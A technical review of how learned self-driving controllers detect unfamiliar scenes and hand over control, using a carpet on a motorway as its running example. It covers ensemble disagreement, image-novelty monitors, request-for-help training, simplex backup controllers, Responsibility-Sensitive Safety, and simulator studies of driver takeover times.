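Models 1 and 2 score the scene as if the carpet were tarmac. The car would stay at full speed if it used either model alone or averaged the scores. Under the worst-case rule, one model with different scores is enough to slow the car down, because the worst score for slowing down is −6 and the worst score for full speed is −10.

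However, the variance doesn't reveal every problem. If all three models scored a path −10, the variance would be zero, even though each score would mean that the path was very unlike an expert's. Developers could also check the scores themselves, but Filos and colleagues found that a single model's score was not useful for predicting crashes.

Choosing from a fixed library of 64 typical paths was 20 times faster than searching for the best path and worked just as well on familiar roads, but it performed noticeably worse in unfamiliar scenes.

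### Roundabouts, hills and odd turns

To test RIP, Filos and colleagues built a benchmark called CARNOVEL. All the controllers learned from CARLA's rule-based autopilot in one simulated town. They then drove through a busy town and through roundabouts, hills and turns at unusual angles, none of which the training town contained. The benchmark had 27 tasks with ten trials each, and a trial counted as a success only if the car reached its destination without a crash or traffic violation.

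The comparison included CIL, which is the simple imitation network described earlier, and Learning by Cheating (LbC), in which a camera-based controller imitates a teacher that receives the simulator's exact data. It also included DIM, which is a single model of the kind that RIP combines, and an optimistic version of RIP that used each path's best score. The table shows success rates in per cent.

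| Controller | Odd turns | Hills | Roundabouts | Busy town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIL | 66 | 60 | 20 | 5 |
| LbC, camera | 0 | 50 | 8 | 20 |
| LbC, teacher | 3 | 5 | 0 | 65 |
| DIM, single model | 74 | 70 | 20 | 47 |
| RIP, best score | 69 | 75 | 6 | 51 |
| RIP, average score | 84 | 98 | 38 | 65 |
| RIP, worst score | 87 | 88 | 42 | 63 |

Using the worst score gave twice the single model's success rate in roundabouts. The choice between the worst score and the average matters less, as the differences are within the margin of error. The success rates are safer to rely on than the paper's figures for infractions per kilometre, which differ by a factor of a thousand between its text and its table.

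The results also suggest that controllers can do well on ordinary benchmarks and still do badly on unfamiliar roads. According to Filos and colleagues, LbC and DIM had almost perfect scores on the standard CARLA challenge, which tests controllers in a town much like the one they were trained in, but scored only 8% and 20%, respectively, in roundabouts.

Filos and colleagues also checked whether disagreement came early enough to be useful. They collected 50 scenes that ended in a crash for RIP and 50 for DIM, and looked at each controller's uncertainty four seconds before impact. RIP's variance was a useful predictor, but DIM's own score was not. At 120 km/h, a car travels 133 metres in four seconds, which is enough distance to stop with hard braking but slightly too little at 4 m/s². They do not report how many false alarms an hour such a warning would cause.

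These tests all concern unfamiliar roads, such as roundabouts, which change most of what the sensors record for many seconds. A carpet on the road changes only a small patch of the scene ahead, so success on CARNOVEL is only indirect evidence that the models would disagree when they encounter one.

### When all the models make the same mistake

Such a group of models, called an ensemble, gives no warning if every member is wrong in the same way. If each of three models has a 50% chance of missing the carpet, all three will miss it in one case out of eight when their errors are independent, but in one case out of two when they always make the same errors.

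Shared errors are likely because the models in an ensemble usually have much in common. *On complementing end-to-end human behavior predictors with planning* (2021) describes a typical ensemble of five models with the same structure and training data, which differ only in their starting values and the order of the examples. The software flags a scene as unfamiliar when the end points of the models' predicted paths spread too far apart. If the recordings contain no carpets, none of the five models has been trained on one.

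The CARNOVEL results partly test this objection. If the models in RIP had always agreed, the best, average and worst scores would have been identical, and it wouldn't have mattered which one the controller used. But in roundabouts, the success rate was 6% with the best score, 38% with the average and 42% with the worst. The models must therefore have disagreed often, and their disagreement contained useful information. The strong form of the objection, that models trained on the same data will agree, is wrong for these scenes.

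But the worst-score version still failed in 29 of its 50 roundabout trials. In some of those, the models may have all made the same error. In others, they may have disagreed about every path, leaving the controller with no good choice. Filos and colleagues show examples of the latter, in which the controller detected that the scene was unfamiliar but failed anyway. An alert could help in such cases, but not if all the models are confidently wrong. Developers can make shared errors less likely by giving the models different sensors or training data.

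### Checking the images instead of the controller

A runtime monitor can also check whether the controller's input resembles its training data, without using the controller's output. In *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Cai and Koutsoukos (2020) tested two such methods in the CARLA simulator.

One method uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then tries to rebuild the image from it. The network rebuilds familiar images almost exactly but tends to make larger errors on unfamiliar ones, so the strangeness score is the squared difference between the original and rebuilt images. The other method uses a one-class network, which learns to map familiar images close to a single point, and scores each image by its squared distance from that point.

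The monitor then compares each new score α with the scores of n calibration images that the network did not train on:

p = (number of calibration scores ≥ α) / n

With 2,040 calibration images, a score that only 20 of them reach gives a p-value of about 0.01. One small p-value means little, so the monitor combines N of them into a quantity called a martingale:

M = ∫₀¹ Π_k ε·p_k^(ε−1) dε

If the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be for familiar images, M averages 1. It becomes very large only when many p-values are small. Ten p-values of 0.5 give an M of about 0.2, while ten of 0.01 give about 180 million.

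For the autoencoder, a cumulative sum then adds up the evidence over time:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + log M_{t−1} − δ)

The constant δ pulls the sum S back towards zero while the images look normal, and the monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold. In one tested setting, δ is 6 and the threshold is 156. A frame with ten p-values of 0.01 has a log M of 19 and adds 19 − 6 = 13 to S, so about 12 such frames trigger an alarm, which takes 0.6 seconds at 20 frames a second.

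The autoencoder gets its ten p-values by rebuilding the same frame ten times with small random variations, so they are not really ten independent pieces of evidence. In one ordinary run, it could not rebuild a speed-limit sign accurately, and the p-values fell until the car had passed the sign. The one-class network uses the last ten frames instead, but Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that these are also closely related. The theoretical false-alarm rate therefore depends on assumptions that do not strictly hold, so the test results matter more.

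### Rain and painted lines

Cai and Koutsoukos first monitored an emergency braking system. One network estimated the distance to an obstacle from camera images, and another controlled the brakes. In each test run, the car approached a stationary vehicle from about 100 metres away at 90 to 100 km/h. The distance network had been trained only on light rain. The rain stayed light in 108 of the 200 runs and became heavier than anything in training in the other 92. In one of the heavier-rain runs, the distance estimate was wrong by almost 11 metres and the car crashed.

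The table shows four of the twelve settings tested. The delay runs from the moment the rain exceeded the training range.

| Monitor | False alarms | Missed alarms | Average delay | Computing time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, N = 10 | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 0.93 s | 37 ms |
| Autoencoder, N = 20 | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 0.92 s | 75 ms |
| One-class network, N = 10 | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 0.89 s | 2 ms |
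| One-class network, N = 20 | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 0.66 s | 2 ms |

None of the twelve settings missed a case of heavy rain, and the worst gave two false alarms. The one-class network is the better choice because it raises the alarm at least as quickly and needs far less computing time. The autoencoder with N = 20 cannot keep up with the camera, which delivers a frame every 50 milliseconds.

The 108 runs with light rain produced no false alarms, but they probably cover too little driving to show that false alarms are rare. If each run lasted about seven seconds, like the ordinary run that the paper describes in detail, they add up to less than 13 minutes. A monitor that averaged 14 false alarms an hour would still have about a 5% chance of raising none in that time. The researchers also seem to have tuned the thresholds on the same 200 runs that they used for the results.

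Rain is easy for these monitors to detect because it changes the whole image. The autoencoder's score adds up the error over all pixels. If the carpet covers 0.1% of the image and the error there is ten times the normal level, the total rises by only 0.9%, which ordinary variation between frames could easily hide. A monitor for small obstacles would have to score the road ahead separately.

In the second experiment, the monitors checked the input of an end-to-end controller that had learned from 14 hours of human driving. Black lines painted on the road were meant to make the car veer off course at a right-hand corner. The monitors correctly detected the lines in all 105 runs, but the car crashed in only 69. Cai and Koutsoukos give neither a false-alarm rate on unpainted roads nor a detection delay for this controller, so the good results from the braking test may not apply to it.

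### SelfOracle and bad weather

In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), Stocco, Weiss and colleagues tried to predict crashes directly. Their monitor, SelfOracle, also measures how well an autoencoder reconstructs the camera image. It fits a gamma distribution to the reconstruction errors from normal driving and sets the alarm threshold so that only a chosen share ε of normal images should exceed it. It averages the error over several frames so that a single odd image does not trigger an alarm.

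Researchers tested SelfOracle with three steering networks on three tracks in a simulator made by the online school Udacity. The networks had been trained in good conditions, at speeds of up to 48 km/h. The researchers then added darkness, rain, snow and fog, and counted how often the monitor raised an alarm at least about four seconds before the car crashed or left the road.

With ε at 5%, the best version predicted 77% of these failures. But only 28% of its alarms in the altered conditions were correct, and it gave false alarms in 4.6% of the three-second windows of normal driving, or roughly 55 an hour. With ε at 1%, false alarms in normal driving fell to about two an hour, but the monitor predicted only 56% of the failures. The paper's introduction gives a false-alarm rate of 1% alongside the 77%, which does not match its results table.

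The monitor's performance hardly fell when the researchers required it to warn six seconds before a crash. They caution against reading too much into this, because the weather on the tracks was bad for long periods and the monitor may have been reacting to snow rather than to signs of a coming crash.

Stocco and colleagues recorded images while the cars drove in a simulator, then scored the monitor on those images afterwards. No alarm made a car slow down, so the experiment cannot show how many of the predicted crashes an alert would have prevented.

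According to *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), another weakness of SelfOracle is that it has no information about what happens inside the driving network. The two share only their training images. An autoencoder may accurately rebuild a scene that the driving network never learned to handle, and it may fail to rebuild a strange cloud that doesn't affect the driving. Uncertainty estimates from the driving network itself avoid this problem, but they can repeat the network's mistakes.

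### Teaching a controller to hand over

The monitors above work alongside a finished controller, but researchers can instead make requests for help part of the training. Much of this work starts from an algorithm called DAgger. Small errors can build up and take a learned controller to places where the expert never drove. To address this, DAgger lets the learner drive, records what the expert would have done in each situation, and retrains the learner on those actions.

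DAgger needs many answers from the expert. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, add that people give poor answers when they cannot feel the car respond. Their SafeDAgger method trains a second network to predict whether the learner's steering will differ from the expert's by more than a set amount. If so, the expert takes over, and only those situations are added to the training data. In a racing simulator, SafeDAgger needed fewer expert answers than DAgger, and its controller drove more laps without a crash.

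Zhang and Cho compared only steering, not braking, which limits the method's use for unfamiliar obstacles. An expert who met the carpet might brake hard in a straight line while the learner drove straight on at full speed. Their steering would be identical, so the second network would learn to classify the learner as safe. The comparison needs to include braking before a system like this could help with the carpet.

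Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, use an ensemble of controllers and let the learner act only if it passes two tests:

|ā − a_expert|² ≤ τ and σ² ≤ χ

Here ā is the average action of the ensemble, a_expert is the expert's action, and σ² is the variance among its members. Using only the variance test trained a better controller than using only the comparison with the expert, for the same loss of safety during training. These experiments used a pendulum and a simulated running robot, but an earlier version, *DropoutDAgger* (2017), included a simple driving experiment. *CubeDAgger* (2025) still uses EnsembleDAgger as the baseline to improve on.

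During training, an expert action is available at every moment, but on the road it is available only if a person is driving in parallel. Without that person, the car can use only the variance test, and the problem of shared errors returns.

*ThriftyDAgger* (2021) uses both novelty and risk to decide when to request human help, and keeps its requests within a budget. A budget is easier to choose than a variance threshold. For instance, if a remote assistance centre can handle requests in 0.1% of checks, developers can set the threshold at the score that 0.1% of past checks exceeded. However, danger does not arrive at a constant rate, so a car that always used its full budget would ask about shadows on a quiet night and run out of requests in a storm.

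Filos and colleagues also developed AdaRIP, a version of RIP that can request help from an expert. When the variance of the chosen path exceeds a threshold, the car requests a path from the expert, follows it and immediately uses it to update its models. On the CARNOVEL tasks where RIP had done worst, the success rate rose as the expert gave more demonstrations. The researchers warn that the method may need many examples and could lose older skills as it learns new ones.

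AdaRIP used the CARLA autopilot as its expert, which answers immediately. A human expert might not answer before the car reached the carpet. The new UN framework also doesn't allow the immediate update, so a manufacturer could use the answers only to retrain the models later.

### What a request should cost

Reinforcement learning trains a controller with rewards and penalties instead of examples. Developers can teach the controller when to ask by adding "request help" to its possible actions and penalizing each request.

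Suppose a crash carries a penalty of 100 points. On an ordinary stretch of road, the controller has a 0.1% chance of crashing, so the expected penalty for driving on is 0.1 points. With a strange object ahead, the chance is 20% and the expected penalty is 20 points. If help always prevents the crash, the rule is the same as for alerts, and the controller should ask for help whenever the penalty for asking is lower than the expected penalty for driving on.

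| Price of a request | Ordinary road | Strange object |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 points | Asks | Asks |
| 1 point | Drives on | Asks |
| 25 points | Drives on | Drives on |

The controller asks for help all the time when the penalty for asking is 0.05 points, and never asks when it is 25 points. Any penalty between 0.1 and 20 points gives the right behaviour here, though the range shrinks if the help is unreliable.

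A badly set penalty for requesting help can also be hard to correct through further training. A controller that always asks gets little practice at driving, so its own driving doesn't improve and asking continues to look worthwhile. If each request carries a single penalty, however long the help lasts, the controller can ask once at the start and leave the whole journey to the expert. A penalty for each second of help prevents this.

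Even a well-chosen penalty for asking for help fails if the controller underestimates the danger. If the simulator never contained anything like the carpet, the controller may classify it as ordinary road and drive on without asking for help.

An uncertainty cut-off is meant to deal with this case. The developers train several networks to estimate the future reward of each action, and the controller requests help whenever their estimates differ by more than a set limit, regardless of the expected cost. The limit can be wrong in the same two ways as the price. If it is below the networks' normal disagreement on ordinary roads, the controller requests help constantly, and if the limit is too high, the controller never does. A sensible way to set either one is to leave some kinds of object out of training and measure how often the controller requests help when it encounters them.

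### Newer driving models

The success rates from 2020 come from small models trained in a single simulated town, so they are weak evidence of how often a current system would fail in a roundabout. Recent papers still use similar methods. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses an ensemble of diffusion models, which produce a path by gradually removing noise from a random one. *Mimir* (2025) also uses diffusion and carries uncertainty from one stage of planning to the next. *DriveMind* (2026), on closed-loop driving, builds on research into measuring the uncertainty of language models. Such research is relevant to vision-language-action models, which turn images and text into driving actions.

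Other recent controllers get their uncertainty from a single model. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* describes two of them. TransFuser++ chooses its speed from a fixed list and can use its confidence in that choice to control the car. It has this confidence estimate for speed but not for steering, and the estimate comes from a softmax, so it can be too high for unfamiliar objects.

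VADv2 gives a probability to each of 4,096 possible paths. A split between passing the carpet on the left and on the right may only mean that both are reasonable. A single set of probabilities does not show whether the model has learned from similar scenes, which is the main reason to keep comparing several models despite the extra computing time. The fixed list of paths also needs testing in unfamiliar scenes, because RIP's list of 64 was adequate on familiar roads but failed on new ones. VADv2's list covers far more manoeuvres, but it was also fixed in advance.

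## Tests of separate safety monitors and backup controllers

The models in an ensemble can all make the same mistake, so many engineers add a second system, simpler than the learned controller, that can take over the brakes and steering. This backup helps only if it detects the danger independently and acts while there is still enough road left to avoid it.

### The simplex architecture

The usual arrangement is the simplex architecture, which has three parts, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). A high-performance controller, such as a learned driving model, does most of the driving but is not guaranteed to be safe. A simple safe controller handles situations that might otherwise become dangerous, and a runtime monitor switches control between the two. Engineers first used the design to test new controllers on safety-critical equipment and to update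 control software while the equipment was running.

The difficulty lies in the timing of the switch. Call a state of the car (its position, speed and heading) recoverable if the backup could bring the car to a safe stop from there without hitting anything. The monitor should leave the learned controller in charge only if

Reach(x, Δ) ⊆ R

Here x is the current state, Δ is the time until the monitor can next intervene, Reach(x, Δ) is the set of states the car could reach in that time, and R is the set of recoverable states. A monitor that waits until a collision is imminent switches too late, because by then the car has left R and the backup controller can't prevent the collision.

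Suppose the backup controller brakes at 7 m/s², its brakes take half a second to act, and the monitor checks ten times a second. At 120 km/h, the monitor must switch to the backup at least 99 metres before a carpet on the road for the car to stop in time. If the backup brakes at only 4 m/s², the distance rises to 159 metres. A backup that brakes more gently must therefore interrupt the learned controller much earlier, including in many cases that the learned controller would have handled well.

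The monitor must also decide when to give control back. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes switching back to the high-performance controller once the system is safe and stable. Without some margin, the two controllers could alternate as the car approached the carpet. The backup would brake until the car was just slow enough to be recoverable, then the learned controller would speed up again, making the car jerk. A developer can prevent this by requiring the car to stay well inside R for a few seconds before switching back.

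### Simplex-Drive

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Runtime Safety Assurance for Learning-enabled Control of Autonomous Driving Vehicles*, built a version called Simplex-Drive. Its learned controller comes from deep reinforcement learning, and its backup uses velocity obstacles, which are sets of velocities that would lead to a collision. In the basic form of this method, a car at position p may not choose a velocity v if

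|(p + v·t) − (q + w·t)| < r for some t between 0 and T

where q and w are the position and velocity of another object, r is the distance to keep from it, and T is how far ahead the software looks. The backup picks a velocity that no object rules out. The carpet has w = 0, so it rules out only velocities that would take the car too close to it within T seconds. The backup can therefore either slow down or steer to one side.

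Chen and colleagues also built a verified unit that switches between the two controllers, and they give a formal proof that the whole framework is correct. They simulated lane changes in dense traffic and report that the car always stayed safe without losing performance, even when the learned controller would have taken it out of the safe states.

Dense traffic is a demanding test of the switching logic because gaps open and close quickly, but a much easier test of perception because the car only has to avoid other vehicles. A proof of this kind covers only objects whose positions the software receives, so it would not apply to a carpet that the sensors missed.

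### Checking where the car could go

*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) tests a simplex system on a one-tenth-scale model car. The monitor uses the car's current state and the controller's latest command to calculate a region that contains every position the car could reach in the next second. If the region touches an obstacle, a backup controller takes over. The time limit for the calculation is 25 milliseconds.

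The monitor calculates a region instead of a single path because its estimate of the car's position is never exact and its model of how the car moves is imperfect. For safety, the region has to be too large rather than too small, which causes some needless switches. Nobody has to analyse the neural network, because the monitor checks only its command. The same check therefore works for learned and hand-written controllers.

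Adding the safety system reduced collisions in most of the settings tested. However, in one setting, at 0.5 metres per second, it made the disparity extender, a hand-written controller that steers towards open space in the lidar scan, go from no collisions to a collision in every run. The backup controller had not been formally verified, so it was not guaranteed to handle the situations in which it took over. A reachability check can correctly find that the current command is dangerous, but switching to the backup still makes things worse if the backup's command is more dangerous.

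The backup also drove no faster than 0.3 metres per second, so the car lost at least 40% of its speed each time the backup replaced a controller driving at 0.5. The study reports the share of time that the learned controllers stayed in charge. Every test of this kind should include that figure, because a monitor could otherwise get a perfect safety record by never letting the learned controller drive.

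A one-second horizon is too short for a motorway. At 120 km/h, the check would first detect a collision with the carpet from 33 metres away, less than half the distance the car needs to stop under hard braking. Stopping takes almost five seconds, but a region calculated that far ahead may become so large that it touches something on nearly every road. One remedy is to calculate one short step under the learned controller, followed by a full stop under the backup controller, whose braking is easier to predict.

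Safety monitors mostly check for collisions, whether the car stays within the drivable area and whether the next manoeuvre is physically possible, as *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out. A path between the cones on a closed ramp can pass all three checks. The paper proposes also checking whether a command would still let the car complete its trip and stay out of restricted areas. This would keep the car off the ramp if the ramp had already been marked as restricted.

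### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A monitor can also compare the distance to each obstacle with a fixed formula. The best-known example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017 in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. For a stationary obstacle straight ahead, the minimum distance is

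d_min = v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v + a·ρ)² / (2b)

where v is the car's speed, ρ its response time, a the most it might accelerate during that time, and b the braking it can be sure to achieve. For a moving vehicle ahead, the full formula subtracts the distance that vehicle would need to stop. Unlike the ordinary stopping distance, the RSS formula allows for a controller that is still accelerating towards the obstacle when the check intervenes.

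For a car at 120 km/h with a response time of 0.5 seconds, a possible acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking of 7 m/s², the minimum distance is 16.7 + 0.25 + 84.2, or about 101 metres. If the perception system detects the carpet at 150 metres, the car can continue for another 49 metres before it must brake. If the system detects it at 80 metres, the car is already too close to stop in time.

If perception never reports the carpet, there is no distance to compare with d_min. The car drives over the carpet at 120 km/h without violating the formula, so an engineer who searched the logs for violations would not find this case.

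RSS includes a separate rule that cars must be careful where visibility is limited. A developer could apply it by capping the car's speed to suit its detection range, as in the earlier calculation. With a range of 80 metres and the values above, the cap is about 105 km/h. The cap applies before the car has detected anything, but it protects only against objects that the car will detect at that range.

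### Predicting danger instead of novelty

Lin and colleagues propose predicting whether the car will break a stated safety rule. The monitors in the previous section instead raised an alarm when the camera image looked unfamiliar. Lin and colleagues argue that this is the wrong thing to measure, because a controller may cope well with unfamiliar input, and the car may stay safe even if one component makes an error.

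For collisions, their rule uses a safety margin:

m = min (distance to obstacle − c)

The minimum covers all obstacles and the next five time steps, and c is the distance the car must keep. A positive margin m means the car stays far enough away. A model predicts the car's path and uses it to predict the margin. The monitor raises an alarm if the predicted margin is smaller than a buffer. The adaptive method described earlier adjusts this buffer based on recent prediction errors. The monitor can also save the cases it predicted badly, train an additional prediction model on them and choose among its models while the car is driving.

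Lin and colleagues tested this in two simulations. In the first, a small car with 21 lidar beams drove round a square of corridors 1.5 metres wide, and the researchers removed some beams or added noise. In the second, a car raced on a two-lane track with up to five other vehicles, after training with only one. The table shows the hardest version of each test, except the one with noisy beams.

| Test | Monitor | Violations predicted | Alarms that were correct | Average warning, out of 5 steps |
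|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, 5 beams missing | Prediction alone | 48% | 100% | 2.9 |
| Corridor, 5 beams missing | With buffer | 56% | 92% | 3.1 |
| Corridor, 5 beams missing | With buffer and retraining | 94% | 76% | 4.8 |
| Track, 5 other vehicles | Prediction alone | 82% | 71% | 4.2 |
| Track, 5 other vehicles | With buffer | 97% | 54% | 4.9 |
| Track, 5 other vehicles | With buffer and retraining | 98% | 59% | 4.9 |

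On the track, the buffer was enough to predict nearly all violations, but almost half of the alarms were false. In the corridor, most of the improvement came from retraining, which requires data from the new conditions. A car meeting those conditions for the first time would have to rely on the version without retraining, which missed 44% of the violations.

These tests compare several ways of predicting danger, but none of them includes a novelty detector, so the case against novelty detection rests on the general argument and the cart-pole experiment described earlier. Stronger gravity and certain pole lengths did make the controller fail in that experiment. The safety margin matched the outcomes much better than a measure of how familiar the cart's movements were, but this was almost inevitable because Lin and colleagues calculated the margin from the same limits on angle and position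 that defined success.

Their argument still holds when the monitor knows what it has to avoid. Predicted danger is a much better reason for an emergency stop than an odd-looking image. But the monitor needs the carpet's position to predict a collision with it, and in these tests it was given that position without error. A novelty alarm doesn't need a position, so it can still justify slowing down a little when the perception system has found nothing definite.

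### How a better controller can weaken its monitor

Developers would like to test the controller and the monitor separately. If the controller by itself would crash h times per kilometre, and the monitor prevents a share c of those crashes, the complete car crashes h·(1 − c) times per kilometre. Measuring h and c takes much less driving than waiting for the complete car to crash. After updating the controller, developers would only have to measure h again.

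Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, show that this shortcut can give the wrong answer, because c depends on the controller. They trained an end-to-end controller in the CARLA simulator and saved five versions during training. The monitor, which did not use machine learning, tracked objects with a lidar that the controller didn't have. It estimated the objects' relative speed from two successive scans and triggered emergency braking if an object was too close.

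Each version drove the same 2,400 scenarios, at up to 50 km/h and with four levels of traffic. The researchers recorded the drives without the monitor, then replayed them with the monitor and let it brake in the last two seconds before each crash. The table shows crashes per 100 kilometres, rounded to whole numbers, with twice the usual number of vehicles.

| | Version 2 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|
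| Crashes without the monitor | 69 | 51 |
| Crashes the monitor prevented | 52 | 31 |
| Crashes the monitor missed | 17 | 20 |
| Share prevented | 75% | 60% |

Without the monitor, version 5 crashed 26% less often than version 2, but with the monitor it crashed 18% more often. A developer who assumed the monitor would still prevent 75% of crashes, as it had with version 2, would have predicted 13 crashes per 100 kilometres for version 5 with the monitor, but the actual figure was 20.

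The monitor prevented a smaller share of crashes partly because training mostly removed failures that it would have caught anyway. This cannot explain why it missed more crashes, so Version 5 must also have caused more of the kinds that the monitor handles badly.

An invented breakdown shows how the numbers in the table could arise. Suppose the monitor prevents 90% of crashes with objects straight ahead and 20% of crashes with objects that come from the side. The table would fit if, without the monitor, version 2 caused 54 frontal crashes and 15 from the side, and version 5 caused 29 and 22. In this example, training almost halves the frontal crashes but adds seven from the side, and the monitor prevents few of those.

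With the monitor, version 5 did worse than version 2 at all four levels of traffic, though the difference at the lowest level was only 4% and could be chance. Version 5 with the monitor was still safer than version 1 with the monitor at every level, so training was not harmful overall. Terrosi and colleagues do not claim that their numbers apply to real cars. Without the monitor, even version 5 crashed about once every three and a half kilometres in the easiest traffic. They present the result as proof that the effect can occur, so a safety case can't be based on the assumption that it won't.

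The simulation also favored the monitor, because a false alarm could not cause a crash. The monitor raised false alarms in 0.4% to 1% of simulation steps, or 144 to 360 an hour at ten steps a second, although many probably came in bursts. On a real road, some of them would have made the car brake hard for no reason with another car close behind.

Developers should therefore test the controller and monitor together after every update, even if the monitor has not changed. Terrosi and colleagues also ask whether training the controller on the monitor's alerts would make the problem worse. This seems plausible, because from these alerts the controller would learn to avoid only the failures that the monitor already catches. For instance, if a lidar monitor never reacts to flat objects, its alerts would not train the controller to avoid the carpet.

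### A language model that chooses the fallback

A monitor that only measures distances cannot recognise that cones mean a ramp is closed, or that traffic lights carried on a lorry do not apply to the road. A large language model can often work this out, but it may take seconds to answer. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) designed a system that accounts for this delay.

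The system starts with a fast check. A small language model converts a description of the scene into an embedding, and the software compares this with stored embeddings from ordinary operation. In simplified form, the anomaly score is

s = 1 − max_i cos(e, e_i)

where e is the new embedding, e_i are the stored ones, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. A scene that resembles none of the stored ones gets a high score. The check is fast because the model doesn't have to write any text.

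If the score exceeds a threshold, the system queries a larger language model. This model reasons in text about whether the anomaly matters and, if it does, chooses a fallback from a list the developers prepared in advance. For a car, the list might include stopping in the lane and stopping on the hard shoulder.

Meanwhile, the planner must keep every fallback on the list possible. It calculates a separate path for each one and requires all the paths to begin with the same commands:

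u_i(t) = u_j(t) for every pair of fallbacks i and j, and every step t < K

K is the longest time, in steps, that the language model may take to answer. The car follows the shared part of the paths while it waits, so it can still carry out whichever fallback the model selects. Without this condition, an instruction to use the hard shoulder might arrive just after the car has passed the last place where it could pull over.

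Sinha and colleagues report that the fast check, even with a fairly small language model, detected anomalies better than GPT models that reasoned step by step. They demonstrated the complete system on quadrotors, small aircraft with four rotors that can hover while waiting for an answer. A car that stopped on a motorway to wait would create a new danger.

The carpet example shows how long a car could wait for the language model. Suppose the fast check raises an alarm at 150 metres, the car is travelling at 120 km/h, and it must still be able to make a hard stop. If the car holds its speed, the model has the 2.1 seconds calculated earlier. If the car brakes at 3 m/s² while it waits, the model has 4.7 seconds. A fallback that involves changing lanes may need more room and leave less time.

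The guarantee also has limits. The planner can keep the listed fallbacks available, but the language model may choose a bad one, such as stopping in the lane beside an empty hard shoulder. If the alarm comes too late, there may be no set of paths that satisfies the condition. If the scene description omits the carpet, the fast check will not raise an alarm.

### Rule-based checks beside learned drivers

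Some companies combine a learned driving model with a separate safety check. Waymo's onboard layer, described earlier, tests each path that its learned model proposes. In January 2026, Nvidia announced a similar arrangement for its driver-assistance software in the Mercedes-Benz CLA. An end-to-end model does the main driving, while a conventional safety system runs in parallel and is meant to provide limits and redundancy.

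General descriptions like these don't show how well the check works. To show that, a company would have to publish how often the check overrides the learned driver, how many of those interventions were necessary, and how many dangerous paths the check let through. Given the results of Terrosi and colleagues, it would also have to publish new figures for each new version of the driver.

Those who prefer a single end-to-end system reply that fixed rules can prevent good decisions. Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy gives the example of a car that must choose between driving through a large puddle and entering the oncoming lane. Entering the oncoming lane is normally dangerous, but it can be the better choice if the road is visibly clear. A check that always forbids it would send the car through the water or leave it stopped at the puddle. Engineers could add exceptions to the rule, but each would require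 the software to judge depth, visibility and traffic, which is much of what the learned driver was supposed to do.

This is a good argument against a check that enforces every traffic rule without exception, but a much weaker one against a check that brakes only when a separate sensor measures something solid in the car's path. Such a check would let the learned system use the empty oncoming lane, and would stop the car from hitting an overturned lorry that the system had failed to recognise. A carpet lying almost flat might still be too low for the sensor to detect.

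## Experiments on drivers asked to take over

If the controller and its monitors cannot deal with the carpet, a person in the driving seat may have to take over. That person has to stop what they are doing, find the hazard and choose a response before the car reaches it. Researchers have timed thousands of people doing this, mostly in driving simulators.

In a typical experiment, the car drives itself while the participant does a second task, such as playing a game on a tablet. Then something blocks the lane, and the car issues a takeover request a fixed number of seconds before it would hit the obstacle. Researchers call this interval the time budget. Takeover time runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate braking or steering, although some studies also count a button press. Researchers judge the quality of the takeover by how hard the driver brakes or swerves, how close the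 car comes to the obstacle and whether the driver checks the mirrors.

### A warning of five or seven seconds

In *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues tested 32 BMW employees in a simulator, on a three-lane motorway at 120 km/h. They told the drivers that the system was flawless and needed no monitoring unless it signalled for help. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle in front swerved and revealed two crashed cars in the lane. At that moment, the system sounded a tone and showed an icon. Half the drivers got this warning five seconds before impact, and the other half got it seven seconds before. A separate group drove the same route manually, with no warning.

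The table shows averages for the 28 automated drives and 13 manual drives in the analysis. The standard deviation (SD) measures how much drivers differed.

| | 5 seconds | 7 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| First braking after the request | 2.06 s (SD 0.34) | 3.10 s (SD 0.66) |
| First steering after the request | 2.27 s (SD 0.66) | 3.65 s (SD 1.33) |
| Peak acceleration, automated group | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
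| Peak acceleration, manual group | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

Drivers given two extra seconds of warning took about one second longer to touch the brake. With five seconds' warning, drivers who braked did so an average of 98 metres before the crashed cars, and a hard stop from the speed they were travelling takes 79 metres. A driver two standard deviations slower to brake would have had only 75 metres left, too little to stop in.

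Drivers took over poorly with either five or seven seconds' warning. Peak acceleration was two to three times as high as in manual driving, and only a minority of those who changed lanes looked over their shoulder first. Failing to look had no consequences because the researchers had left the middle lane empty. With five seconds' warning, three drivers made an unnecessary full stop or swerved onto the hard shoulder. The difference in acceleration between the two groups could be due to chance, but the difference from manual driving is too large for that, even with so few drivers.

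The carpet would be harder to deal with than two crashed cars, which are obvious as soon as a driver looks up. A driver who looks up from a bright tablet at an unlit road may need several more seconds to find a dark, flat object.

### Handovers without an emergency

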